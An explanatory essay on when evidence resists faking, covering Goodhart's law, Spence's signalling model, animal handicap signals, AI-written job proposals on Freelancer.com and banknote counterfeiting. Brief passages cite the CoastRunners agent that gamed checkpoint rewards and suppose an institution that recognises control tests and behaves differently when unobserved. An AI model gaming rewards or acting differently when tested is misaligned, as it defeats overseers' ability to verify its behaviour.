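# Costly signals and hard-to-fake evidence: when can a measurement resist manipulation?

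## What makes a signal expensive to fake

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people gain by scoring well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, at a conference of monetary economists in Australia, while discussing the then new doctrine of monetary targeting. He suggested that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, Goodhart thought of this as a throwaway remark. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

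Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a regularity may have been real when the data were collected but depended on the institutions then in force, which a new rule changes. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives a classroom example. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students forward, the link will probably disappear. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade depends on seating, grades become a worse measure of learning, because students now want the seat for its own sake. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways optimising a metric can go wrong. Deliberate gaming of this kind is only one of them, but it is the one that concerns anyone who has to rely on evidence from an interested party.

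Some measures stay reliable even when people have a reason to fake them. Shops accept banknotes from anyone, yet nearly all the banknotes in circulation are genuine. A passable forgery is expensive to make, whereas a weak student can imitate a strong one simply by sitting in the front row. Goodhart's law therefore raises the question of when faking a signal takes more money or effort than producing a genuine one, or at least more than the faker could gain.

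Concern about AI is a major reason this question matters now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more of the work, and proposes indicators of this loss, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. By the end, according to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people still have their votes and formal authority, but actual power has moved elsewhere. Turnout figures and signed approvals could look normal throughout. Economists and biologists have studied for half a century how signals can resist faking, and whether any sign of human control could do so is a hard case of that problem.

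### Spence's job market

In economics, a signal is an observable action or feature from which a receiver infers something it cannot see. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the receiver is an employer who cannot tell before hiring how much an applicant will produce. Spence kept the word "signal" for features that applicants can change at a cost, with education as the main example, and used "indices" for features they cannot change, such as age. Whether a feature works as a signal or an index depends partly on how much it costs to change. A borrower could buy a house to impress a lender, but the cost so far exceeds the gain that nobody does, so owning a house works as an index in the loan market.

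In Spence's numerical example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, and the employer pays each worker what it believes that worker will produce. Education adds nothing to output. Getting y units of education costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2, counting time and strain as well as fees. If the employer believes that anyone with at least R units of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, workers will choose either no education or exactly R units, since any other amount adds cost without raising pay.

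A less able worker earns 1 without education and keeps 2 − R after meeting the requirement, so skipping it is better if R > 1. A more able worker who meets the requirement keeps 2 − R/2, which is more than 1 if R < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At R = 1.5, a less able worker who met the requirement would keep 0.5 instead of 1, while a more able worker keeps 1.25. After hiring, the employer finds that the educated workers produce 2 and the others 1, as expected, so it keeps offering the same wages and the next applicants make the same choices. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which those with the quality send the signal and those without it do not.

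A signal can separate more productive workers from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive less, which Spence calls the critical assumption. If a unit of education costs the less able *a* and the more able *b*, the employer's requirement must lie between 1/*a* and 1/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1/2, that range is 1 to 2. If a new technology halves the cost of study for everyone, the range becomes 2 to 4, and the employer can restore the separation by requiring more education. If the technology instead lowers the less able worker's cost to that of the more able, no requirement will separate them. The worry about AI tools that write job applications is that they equalise costs in this way.

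Separation also leaves honest signallers worse off. Suppose half the workers belong to each group. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With an education requirement of 1.5, the more able keep 1.25 and the less able 1, so both groups are worse off than without signalling. Spence notes that raising the requirement further improves the sorting "not one bit" and only uses up resources.

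When the requirement falls below the window, the signal fails. If the requirement is 0.4 and an employer pays educated workers 1.5 and uneducated workers 1, everybody gets the education, because after its cost a less able worker keeps 1.1 and a more able worker keeps 1.3. The employer then learns nothing from the signal, which economists call pooling. Pooling can persist for a long time, because any worker who alone skipped the useless credential would end up with less. It can occur even if education costs both groups the same.

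When the requirement is between 0.5 and 1 in Spence's example, the credential can be partly honest, with some less able workers getting it and others not. At a requirement of 0.8, every less able worker would want the credential if it paid 2, and none would if it paid only the average of 1.5. The balance is at a wage of 1.8, where less able workers are indifferent to getting the credential and one in five credentialed workers is a fake. The share of fakes rises steadily as the requirement falls, reaching half at 0.5, where the credential carries no information. Biologists call a partly honest outcome like this a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, ran computer simulations that could produce either a hybrid equilibrium or fully honest, costly signalling, and evolution was far more likely to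 reach the hybrid. It seems reasonable to expect that in many human institutions, too, some fakes get through but the signal remains informative.

Losing the signal altogether can do more harm than a wasted fee. George Akerlof studied markets in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. In such a market, sellers of poor cars may drive out all other sellers, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001).

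The employer in Spence's model eventually learns how much each worker produces. Without that information, it could hold a mistaken belief about the signal indefinitely. Spence notes that this does happen with beliefs about levels of education that nobody chooses, because no data contradict them.

### Peacocks, sparrows and the cost of cheating

Biologists ran into the same problem with animal signals. A peahen cannot see a peacock's genetic quality, and a poor male would gain by looking like a good one. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden that endangers the male. He came to regard this handicap principle as a law for all animal communication: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Many theorists were unconvinced, but opinion turned in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males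 choose how much to invest in display and a given display is a greater burden on a poor male than on a good one. In equilibrium the better males display more and the females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that Zahavi's major claims "are thus vindicated", and John Maynard Smith, a leading critic, publicly apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting.

Penn and Számadó (2019) tell this history in *The Handicap Principle* to argue that biologists drew the wrong lesson from it. Grafen's model is nearly identical to the one Spence published seventeen years earlier, although Grafen called the economic models "fundamentally different". Signals in Grafen's model are honest because the marginal cost of display is higher for a poor male than for a good one, not because display is wasteful. The result that honest males bear a positive cost depends on a separate assumption Grafen added, that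 the worst males bear no cost.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, use a toy model to show that honest signals need not be costly as long as exaggeration is. In the model, an animal can claim any quality up to its true one at no cost, but any higher claim is fatal. Every animal therefore claims exactly its true quality, and receivers can believe every claim. The threat of death keeps the signals honest even though no animal dies. Lachmann and colleagues also show that a smooth cost curve works if it bends sharply enough around the true quality.

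Later work has further weakened the link between honesty and cost. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general solution for these games and found that an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, including a negative one, where the display benefits its sender whatever the receiver does. Penn and Számadó add that the cost of sending need not differ between good and bad senders if the benefits differ. A hungry chick gains more from a worm than a full chick does, so loud begging can be honest even when it is equally risky for both. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested experimentally in people whether costs to good senders are enough to keep signals honest, as the handicap account holds, or whether the trade-off has to differ between good and bad senders. The results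 supported the trade-off account.

Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the sparrow, which is probably the most useful part of their paper for anyone designing an indicator. Male sparrows have a black bib whose size indicates how well they fight. A large bib takes almost no resources to grow, but a rival who doubts it can come closer or start a fight, and other birds attack males whose bibs exaggerate their ability. Lachmann and colleagues use the sparrow as an idealised case and admit that biologists dispute the example. A peahen can't test a male in this way, because the quality of his genes shows only in the offspring, long after she has chosen. From this they predict that cheap signals will work where the receiver can check the claim or where the two sides want the same thing, and that costly signals will be necessary elsewhere.

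They also expect honesty to be less stable when it depends on the cost of producing the signal than when receivers impose the cost. In the first case, natural selection favours any animal that can produce the signal at a lower cost, and a series of such changes can bring the system down. In the second, the animals that bear the cost cannot reduce it, and the receivers have little reason to. Something similar should hold for people, except that a forger can deliberately look for a less costly method rather than wait for a mutation.

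Punishment can fall on honest senders too, because receivers punish what they think a sender claimed. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds end up in fights.

### When faking pays

Cost can therefore fall on a faker in two places, during production and after discovery. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, applies this distinction to human speech and observes that a punishment deters only if it is large enough to offset what the deceiver stands to gain. A little arithmetic puts both costs on one scale. Let V be the prize for a successful fake, c the cost of producing it, p the probability that the receiver detects it, and F the penalty on detection. The faker always pays c, collects V with probability 1 − p, and pays F with probability p. For someone who cares only about the average result, faking pays when

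(1 − p)V > c + pF.

Spence's less able worker faces no risk of detection, so p is 0. V is the pay difference of 1 and c is R, so faking is worthwhile whenever R is below 1. For the sparrow, by contrast, c is close to zero, and all the deterrence comes from p and F.

Suppose a fake costs 20 to produce, wins a prize of 100 if it goes undetected, and brings a penalty of 100 if it is caught. If the receiver catches half of all fakes, the faker expects to collect 50 and pay 20 + 50 = 70, and so does better to stay honest. If the receiver catches only one fake in ten, the faker expects to collect 90 and pay 20 + 10 = 30, for an average profit of 60. Faking is profitable when the detection rate is below 40 per cent. The table adds a faker who has also found a way to produce the fake for 5.

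| Production cost c | Detection probability p | Expected prize | Expected cost | Average gain from faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 90 | 30 | +60 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 90 | 15 | +75 |

A more capable faker tends to move down this table, because the skill that lowers the cost of producing a fake usually also makes it harder to tell from the original. With these figures, the lower production cost is worth 15 to the faker and the lower detection rate is worth 80, since every undetected fake both wins the prize and avoids the penalty. A receiver who tracks only the cost of forgery may therefore miss most of the faker's gain.

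A heavier penalty helps up to a point. At a detection rate of one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 700 to deter the same faker, and at one in a hundred it would have to exceed 7,900. Few people or firms have that much to lose relative to the prize, and it is not clear what, if anything, an AI system would lose. Heavy penalties also deter honest senders, for the same reason that applies to misread sparrows. With a penalty of 700, an honest sender with costs of 5 would lose slightly by taking part if the receiver wrongly accused them 12 per cent of the time. Penalties also work only if the receiver can hold somebody responsible for the claim. Marsili gives the example of reposting on social media, which spreads a falsehood nearly as well as an original post but lets the sender say afterwards that the statement was somebody else's.

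The cost c is the lowest cost of producing a convincing fake, but the designer of an indicator can consider only the methods they have thought of. An optimiser, meaning any person, firm or AI system that searches for the least costly way to a high score, may find another. An AI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect checkpoint rewards without finishing the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which cites that case, argues that general-purpose AI faces the same problem on a larger scale: any practical measure of what people want leaves many things out, the measure can diverge from the goal in each of those respects, and nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. If that is right, any estimate of c is an upper limit, which a better optimiser can only lower.

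Some of the remedies Manheim lists fit the inequality quite well. Designers can try to game their own metric before they publish it, which gives a better estimate of c. They can combine conflicting measures, so that a faker has to satisfy all of them. They can keep the metric secret, pick it after the fact or randomise its weights, so that nobody knows what to fake. Each remedy has drawbacks, and those of secrecy are perhaps the worst, because people distrust a standard they cannot see and whoever holds the secret can abuse it. Limiting the reward also helps, since a smaller V attracts fewer fakers.

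### Where the cost can come from

Designers have used at least six ways to make evidence hard to fake, and some should hold up better than others against a more capable faker.

- **Effort.** A degree takes years and a tailored letter takes an evening. Effort separates people only while it comes harder to those without the quality, and a machine that does the work for everyone removes the difference.
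- **Materials.** A forger needs special paper, ink or metal, and the equipment to work it. This raises c, until copying technology improves or a supplier starts to sell to the wrong customer.
- **Physical history.** Age and use leave traces in an object, and nobody can go back and change what happened to it. Spence counted police and service records among the indices for the same reason. A faker has to imitate the traces or alter the record, so the protection is only as good as the receiver's ability to notice.
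- **Independent witnesses.** If an employer reports the same wages that a worker declares, the worker cannot lie alone. Witnesses multiply the chance of detection: three of them who each expose a fake 30 per cent of the time will together expose about 66 per cent. That holds only if they fail separately. Three witnesses who rely on the same source are one witness. An auditor who checks the claim directly is a further witness, at the receiver's expense.
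- **Computational hardness.** For some mathematical problems every known method needs infeasibly much computation, and a digital signature makes forgery as hard as solving one of them. The cost falls on machines as heavily as on people, and it lasts until somebody finds a better method.
- **Causal effect.** Some claims are about what causes what, and a receiver can test them by changing one thing, ideally at random, and watching what follows. Suppose that an institution claims to be under human control, in the sense that people's own decisions determine what it does. If changing those decisions changes the outcome, time after time, then an institution that wants to keep up the appearance has to let the decisions take effect, and the cheapest fake becomes the real thing. The exception is an institution that can recognise the test and behaves differently the rest of the time.

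## Job applications on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short digital jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers around the world apply for them. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. The platform ranks applicants mainly by their record on the site, and the employer, who has almost never worked with any of them before, picks one or leaves the job unfilled. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal with one click. Employers cannot see who used it. Within a few months, tailored proposals came to take far less effort to write while the hiring process stayed much the same, which makes the site a useful natural experiment.

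Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they drew. To measure how well workers tailored their proposals to each job, they had a language model score proposals on nine questions, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the applicant has read the details and understands the goal. The other four concern qualities that carry over between proposals, such as clear English and relevant experience. Scores on the first five count double, but they drop to zero if the text is more than 96 per cent identical to another proposal by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

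Click records also show that before ChatGPT, applicants took about a minute and a half on average between opening a job post and applying. With 29 applicants per job, that adds up to more than 40 minutes of writing for each job won, which may have deterred some applicants even though the time for a single application seems too short to matter.

### What employers paid for tailoring

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher, about 3 points, improved an applicant's chance of winning a job as much as bidding $25.67 less, other things equal. Winning bids averaged $113. Employers were willing to pay more for the five job-specific qualities, but Galdin and Silbert detected no such effect for the four general ones. This fits Spence's account, since a worker can reuse general text but has to tailor a proposal afresh for each job. Workers with higher scores also finished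 more of their jobs with a five-star rating. That link shrank by about 41 per cent once Galdin and Silbert allowed for time spent on the proposal, so the proposal seems to have worked largely as evidence of effort.

For the later period they used jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when the market had had time to settle.

| Observed on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
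| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Premium for one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Premium for one standard deviation better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

The tailoring premium fell by 42 per cent. The premium per point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3, because scores had also become more spread out. Employers still paid something for a higher score, though scores no longer predicted good work. The later comparison of ratings covers only 1,659 hires, but these are enough to rule out a link between scores and ratings as strong as the earlier one. Employers may have been slow to notice the change. In Spence's model, employers learn from experience, but the 33,000 jobs in the earlier sample came from almost 20,000 employers, most of whom had little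 experience to learn from.

Before ChatGPT, doubling the time spent on an application went with a 3.5-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star job. Afterwards the difference was still 3.2 percentage points, but employers could no longer infer that effort from the text. Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 points on average, and those that took longer scored lower.

### Who gains when anyone can write a good letter

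Galdin and Silbert could not tell from these observations whether less able workers now win a larger share of jobs, so they built a structural model, meaning a model of workers' and employers' choices, and fitted its parameters to data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market as if proposals took no effort to write and were uninformative. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability won jobs 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Without the signal, employers rely more on price, and more able workers tend to charge more because they have better alternatives. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers as a group gained by less than 1 per cent, because the savings from lower pay slightly outweighed the losses from weaker work.

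The real shift could be smaller, since more than half of the premium survived, or larger, if employers keep paying for a meaningless score. The model also has no direct measure of ability, so Galdin and Silbert infer it from how much effort each worker put into applying, using Spence's assumption that effort is easier for more able workers.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the platform's own tool, which came with membership plans from $8.95 a month. It compares the change among workers who gained access with the change among those who did not (a difference-in-differences design). The data cover eight months and 5 million letters for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language. Using the tool raised tailoring, measured here by shared keywords, by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points from a base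 of 7 per cent. That estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect tapered off after two months. The best writers improved 27 per cent less than the weakest.

Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 per cent, and the correlation with job offers by 79 per cent. The tool wrote only 17 per cent of the letters, but an employer who cannot tell which ones has to give less weight to all of them. Unlike the estimates for individual workers, the two declines are before-and-after comparisons, so they may include the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month before the tool.

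*Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University study, also found in two field experiments that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most. The improved letters did not bring more interview invitations, because AI mostly improved standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. This helps applicants who write their own letters only if recruiters can distinguish those letters from AI-written ones.

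### Spence's example with equal costs

In Spence's example, meeting a requirement R raises a worker's pay from 1 to 2, and costs a less able worker R but a more able one only R/2. Now suppose the requirement is a letter, and AI cuts the less able worker's cost of y units of quality from y to y/2. Workers in both groups keep 2 − R/2 if they meet the requirement and 1 if they do not, and

2 − R/2 > 1 exactly when R < 2.

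Both groups meet any requirement below 2, are indifferent at exactly 2, and meet none above it. Therefore, no requirement attracts one group and puts off the other.

Suppose half the workers belong to each group and the requirement is 1.5. The employer finds that workers who meet it produce 1.5 on average, and cuts their pay to match. Meeting the requirement then leaves a worker with 0.75, less than the 1 they would get by not meeting it, so workers stop meeting it and the employer ends up paying everyone 1.5. If the requirement is 0.8, workers who meet it still keep 1.1, so they all continue to write letters, even though the employer can't use them to distinguish the two groups.

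At 1.5, both groups are better off after the collapse than they were under separation. But Spence's employer hires everybody, while on Freelancer.com dozens of people compete for one job, so losing the signal changes who gets hired.

If AI closes only part of the gap, the signal can still separate the groups. For example, if each unit costs the less able 0.6, a requirement between 1.67 and 2 would still do so.

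### When signals survive AI

Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia Business School, argued to Benzell and Fradkin in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI need not make applications less informative. The episode is named after his paper with Pablo Hernandez-Lagos and Nataliya Wright. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on the covariance between a person's ability without AI and the boost AI gives to their application. Weak applicants can pass for strong ones if they gain most, but if strong applicants gain most, the differences grow and an employer should ask everyone to use AI. Cowgill gives the example of a trained artist, who can describe a picture to an image generator far better than a novice can. He adds that on many tests, though, strong candidates already score near the maximum, so only weak ones have room to improve.

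For cover letters, the evidence so far supports the pessimistic case. The weakest writers gained the most both on Freelancer.com and in the Tilburg experiments, although writing skill is only a rough guide to ability at the job. Cui and colleagues report that in Cowgill's survey experiment, AI made employers and investors less accurate in their screening.

Two theoretical models from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether strong and weak applicants still send different letters when AI is available. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) identifies conditions under which they send the same letter. In this model, AI providers charge a membership fee and a price for use. Weaker applicants save more effort with AI, so they subscribe, while stronger ones still write without it.

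An invented example shows how this can lead to pooling, where stronger and weaker applicants send the same letter. Writing by hand, each unit of quality costs a weaker applicant 1 and a stronger one 0.5. With a subscription, which costs 0.32, each unit takes only editing, which costs the weaker applicant 0.2 and the stronger one 0.15. At quality 0.4, the weaker applicant's total cost is 0.4 with or without a subscription, and the stronger applicant's is 0.2 by hand. Beyond that point, an extra unit costs the weaker applicant 0.2 and the stronger one, still writing by hand, 0.5, so the stronger applicant's cost advantage shrinks. It does not return to 0.2 until quality 4, when both subscribe and the stronger applicant's total cost is 0.92. Vaccari assumes that employers credit an unusually good letter to a stronger applicant only if the cost advantage is larger at that quality than at the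 quality of the common letter. Standing out would therefore cost the stronger applicant at least another 0.72 but raise pay by only 0.5, from the average of 1.5 to 2, so the stronger applicant sends the same letter of quality 0.4 as everyone else.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output by the unit and submit it as their own. Weaker workers buy some or all of what they submit and the strongest produce everything themselves, but employers can still tell them apart by how much they submit. Purchases by weaker workers raise the amount that stronger ones must submit, so the strongest work harder than before unless AI is very cheap. Where the work has no value of its own, as with homework and presumably cover letters, no worker gains and most lose, while their spending goes to AI firms. That spending does not disappear even when the price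 is close to zero, because workers then need proportionately more output to stand out.

The models differ in how AI firms charge. Cetemen and Ozdenoren assume one price per unit and no membership fee, so a stronger worker can always buy the next unit at the same price as a weaker one. In Vaccari's model, a membership fee can keep stronger applicants from using AI while weaker ones use it, and the next unit then costs the weaker applicants less. If providers with identical tools compete, the fee can fall to zero and the price of use to the cost of computing, which again separates stronger applicants from weaker ones.

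The fee for the tool on Freelancer.com is unlikely to keep many strong applicants away. As in Vaccari's model, the tool had a monthly fee and no charge per letter, but the fee was only $8.95 for up to 100 applications, and workers with access already sent 85 per cent of the applications. The data fit better with a condition that Cetemen and Ozdenoren mention in their conclusion. Separation can fail if skill with AI varies independently of ability, because the signal then starts to measure skill with AI. Scores on Freelancer.com became more varied but stopped predicting good work, as one would expect if they now mostly reflected who had used AI and how well.

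### What employers use instead

Employers have come to rely more on applicants' records. The premium for a better reputation rose by about two thirds between the two periods Galdin and Silbert studied, and Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between review scores and callbacks rose by 5 per cent after the tool's launch. A long record of completed jobs is harder to produce than a letter, but newcomers do not have one, and 84 per cent of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site.

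Employers can instead watch applicants work. In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10 per cent of a job before offering the rest. For more valuable work, according to the article, employers will probably use live interviews and tests. The accountancy body ACCA has made a similar change, moving its session exams from remote sitting back to test centres in March 2026 wherever it has centres.

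Supervised work trials are also the harder-to-fake signal in Vaccari's model. If employers can offer enough trials, the trials alone deter weaker applicants from imitating stronger ones, whatever AI costs. If employers can't offer enough, adding more can backfire, because a monopoly AI provider may respond by redesigning and repricing its tool for weaker applicants, which makes them indistinguishable from stronger ones again (pooling).

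Freelancer.com could also show employers how long each applicant spent on a proposal, since that still predicts good work. But this time would probably stop predicting good work once applicants knew employers could see it, because anyone can leave a browser window open without working on the proposal.

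## Counterfeit banknotes and coins

A shopkeeper who takes a £20 note cannot see whether the Bank of England issued it, just as an employer cannot see how much an applicant will produce. The note's material and print are the signal. Spence's able workers pay for their education, but an honest customer pays nothing to send this signal, and the central bank pays very little. Casemine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary of a 1932 House of Lords judgment, reports that two of the five judges put the Bank of Portugal's printing costs for replacing some 208,000 notes at £8,922, less than 1 per cent of the notes' face value of about £1.1 million.

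Counterfeiters pay more per note than a central bank mainly because they print far fewer notes. Suppose the plates and presses for a convincing £20 note cost £1 million. A central bank that prints a billion notes spends a tenth of a penny per note on this equipment. A counterfeiter who prints 20,000 spends £50 per note, which is more than the note is worth. Printing more would lower the cost per note, but Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, point out that every attempt to spend a fake risks discovery, and passing many of them quickly attracts the police.

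### Layers of defence

A banknote's first layer of protection is its material. Traditional notes use cotton and linen paper, which feels different from ordinary paper, and many countries have moved to polymer, a thin plastic. The next layer is intaglio printing, in which a press forces the sheet into the ink-filled grooves of an engraved plate and leaves ridges that a finger can feel. The Bank of England's polymer notes also have transparent windows, holograms and colour-changing features, according to the trade site Retail Insight Network. Anyone can check these layers in a few seconds. The European Central Bank (2026) calls its version of the check "feel, look and tilt" in *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025*.

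Machines check other features. A counterfeiter could buy the detectors that shops and cash machines use and practise on them, so central banks add secret features that only their own equipment can read. Secrecy has fewer drawbacks here than in the metrics Manheim discusses, because the public can check other features. According to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*, the cash industry finds the vast majority of fakes when it sorts used notes, while the public, shops and police searches find a smaller number. Most fakes leave circulation quickly, often after a single use.

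All the visible layers depend on counterfeiters being unable to get the right equipment and ink. *Anti-Counterfeiting for Polymer Banknotes Based on Polymer Substrate Fingerprinting* (2021) calls this a fundamental limitation, since professional counterfeiters often buy the same or equivalent supplies from manufacturers around the world. The best-known example is the "Supernote", a fake $100 note that Quercioli and Smith attribute to North Korea. Its makers bleached real $1 notes to get genuine paper for a dollar a sheet, then printed on it with the intaglio process that the US government uses. Quercioli and Smith write that banks cannot detect the Supernote.

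### How hard people look

Security features only help if people check them, and checking takes time. In Quercioli and Smith's model, counterfeiters decide whether to make fakes and how good to make them, while people decide how hard to examine each note before accepting it. The chance *v* of spotting a fake depends on the ratio of effort to quality, so a fake that is twice as good takes twice the effort to catch at the same rate.

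Suppose a counterfeiter makes *x* notes of face value *D*. Production costs *c*(*q*), which rises with the quality *q*, and the expected legal penalty is *L*. If the police seize nothing beforehand, a fraction 1 − *v* of the notes get past the public. New counterfeiters enter until there is no profit left, which happens when

(1 − *v*)*xD* = *c*(*q*) + *L*.

This is the break-even case of the first section's condition for profitable faking, except that *L* does not depend on whether anyone spots a particular note. Quercioli and Smith assume that the police eventually catch every counterfeiter.

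The public plays what has been called a hot potato game with counterfeit money. Someone who accepts a fake loses money only if they fail to notice it and the next person or bank does notice. If one note in 10,000 is fake and everyone spots half the fakes, the expected loss on a $100 note is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $100, or a quarter of a cent, which justifies little more than a glance. Because the loss depends on the next person noticing the fake, checking is more worthwhile when other people check.

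The table follows an example in the paper, with rounder numbers. Each counterfeiter makes 2,000 notes and expects a penalty of 10,000. Production cost rises with the square of quality, and the effort needed to catch a fake of a given quality rises with the square of the detection rate. A quarter of transactions are with banks, which catch 80 per cent of fakes. The last two columns show values relative to those for the note worth 10.

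| Face value | Fakes spotted | Takings from the rest | Production cost | Checking effort | Share of notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 12,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 60% | 16,000 | 6,000 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 72% | 28,000 | 18,000 | 9.7 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 76% | 48,000 | 38,000 | 15.7 | 0.54 |

At a face value of 5, a counterfeiter's takings could at best cover the penalty, so nobody makes fakes and nobody needs to check for them. As the value rises, counterfeiters make better fakes, but people increase their checking effort by even more and catch a larger share. The proportion of fakes in circulation first rises and then falls, because when a lot of money is at stake, even a small risk of receiving a fake makes people careful.

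To test the model, Quercioli and Smith used US Secret Service records for 1995 to 2004, which cover 5.6 million fake notes that the authorities seized before they entered circulation and 8.5 million "passed" notes, discovered only after someone had accepted them. If all fakes were equally good, the ratio of all fakes to passed ones would have to rise twentyfold between the $5 and the $100 note to keep counterfeiters' profits at zero. The ratio less than doubles, which the model explains by counterfeiters making better fakes of higher-value notes. The records support this, since counterfeiters used cheap digital methods such as scanners and colour printers for 81 per cent of passed $5 fakes but only 43 per cent of passed $100 fakes.

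The predicted fall at high values is harder to find. For every million genuine notes in circulation, there were about 2 passed fakes a year at $1, 19 at $5, just over 70 at $10 and $20, 50 at $50 and 81 at $100. Quercioli and Smith also look at the euro, which has larger notes, and find that the rate for the €500 is less than a tenth of the rate for the €200. Hoarding could produce the same pattern, since people don't try to pass notes they keep in a safe.

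Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Banks, which inspect notes that commercial banks send in and so find fakes that everyone else has missed. The ratio of fakes found there to fakes found elsewhere was highest for $1 notes and fell steadily up to the $50. Low-value fakes are the crudest, but they get through because hardly anyone examines a small note. The ratio rose again at $100, perhaps because commercial banks miss the best fakes.

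Forgery also became much cheaper over the period the records cover. Digital methods accounted for 14 per cent of passed $20 fakes in 1995 and 88 per cent in 1998. From 1970 to 1985 the authorities seized about 90 per cent of counterfeit money before it circulated, but between 2000 and 2007 only about 20 per cent. The model predicts that this share will fall when fakes become cheaper. It may also have fallen partly because someone who prints a few notes at home has no large stock for the police to find.

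Canada introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s, and the rate of passed fakes fell by between 93 and 99 per cent for each denomination, though only temporarily. Colour printing was then rare and expensive, and people could see at once if the colours were missing, so the change raised both the cost of a fake and the chance of detection. Heavier penalties have a weaker effect in the model because they reduce counterfeiting but also lead people to check notes less.

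### Counterfeit rates and the round pound

Counterfeits of the main currencies are now rare. The European Central Bank counted 444,000 fake euro notes withdrawn in 2025, or 14 per million genuine notes, down from 18 in 2024, according to Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*. About 80 per cent were €20 or €50 notes. Most of the fakes were easy to spot because their security features were poor or missing, according to The Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB*.

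The Bank of England reports a counterfeiting rate of less than 1 in 24,390 notes for 2025, or about 41 per million. It removed some 200,000 fakes from circulation that year, twice as many as in 2024, when the number was the lowest in more than 30 years, according to Retra (2026). The Bank attributes the decline since 2019 to polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, police work and the move to electronic payments. The move to electronic payments has nothing to do with the design of the notes, so the decline probably overstates how much harder the notes have become to fake.

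These rates also understate the risk for someone who accepts cash. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* objects that they divide by all the notes in existence, including those in savings, and proposes counting only notes used for payments. If one note in five were used for payments, the euro's rate would rise from 14 to 70 per million. Scottish banknotes had a much higher rate of about 376 per million in 2024, according to UK Finance's *Counterfeit notes*. One possible reason is that three commercial banks issue them in different designs, so fewer people know what a genuine one looks like.

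The round British pound coin, which the Royal Mint issued in 1983, did far worse than any of these notes. A Mint survey reported in the trade magazine Convenience Store found that one coin in 50 was fake, more than double the 2003 level. By March 2014 the Mint believed that 3 per cent were fake, or about £45 million in coins, according to *Quids in* (Williams, 2014). That agrees with the figure of 1.5 billion coins in circulation in Everything Zoomer's *Royal Mint introducing 12-sided pound coins* (2015). A survey in May 2015 put the share slightly lower, at 2.55 per cent, according to HuffPost's *How Many Fake Pound Coins Are There*.

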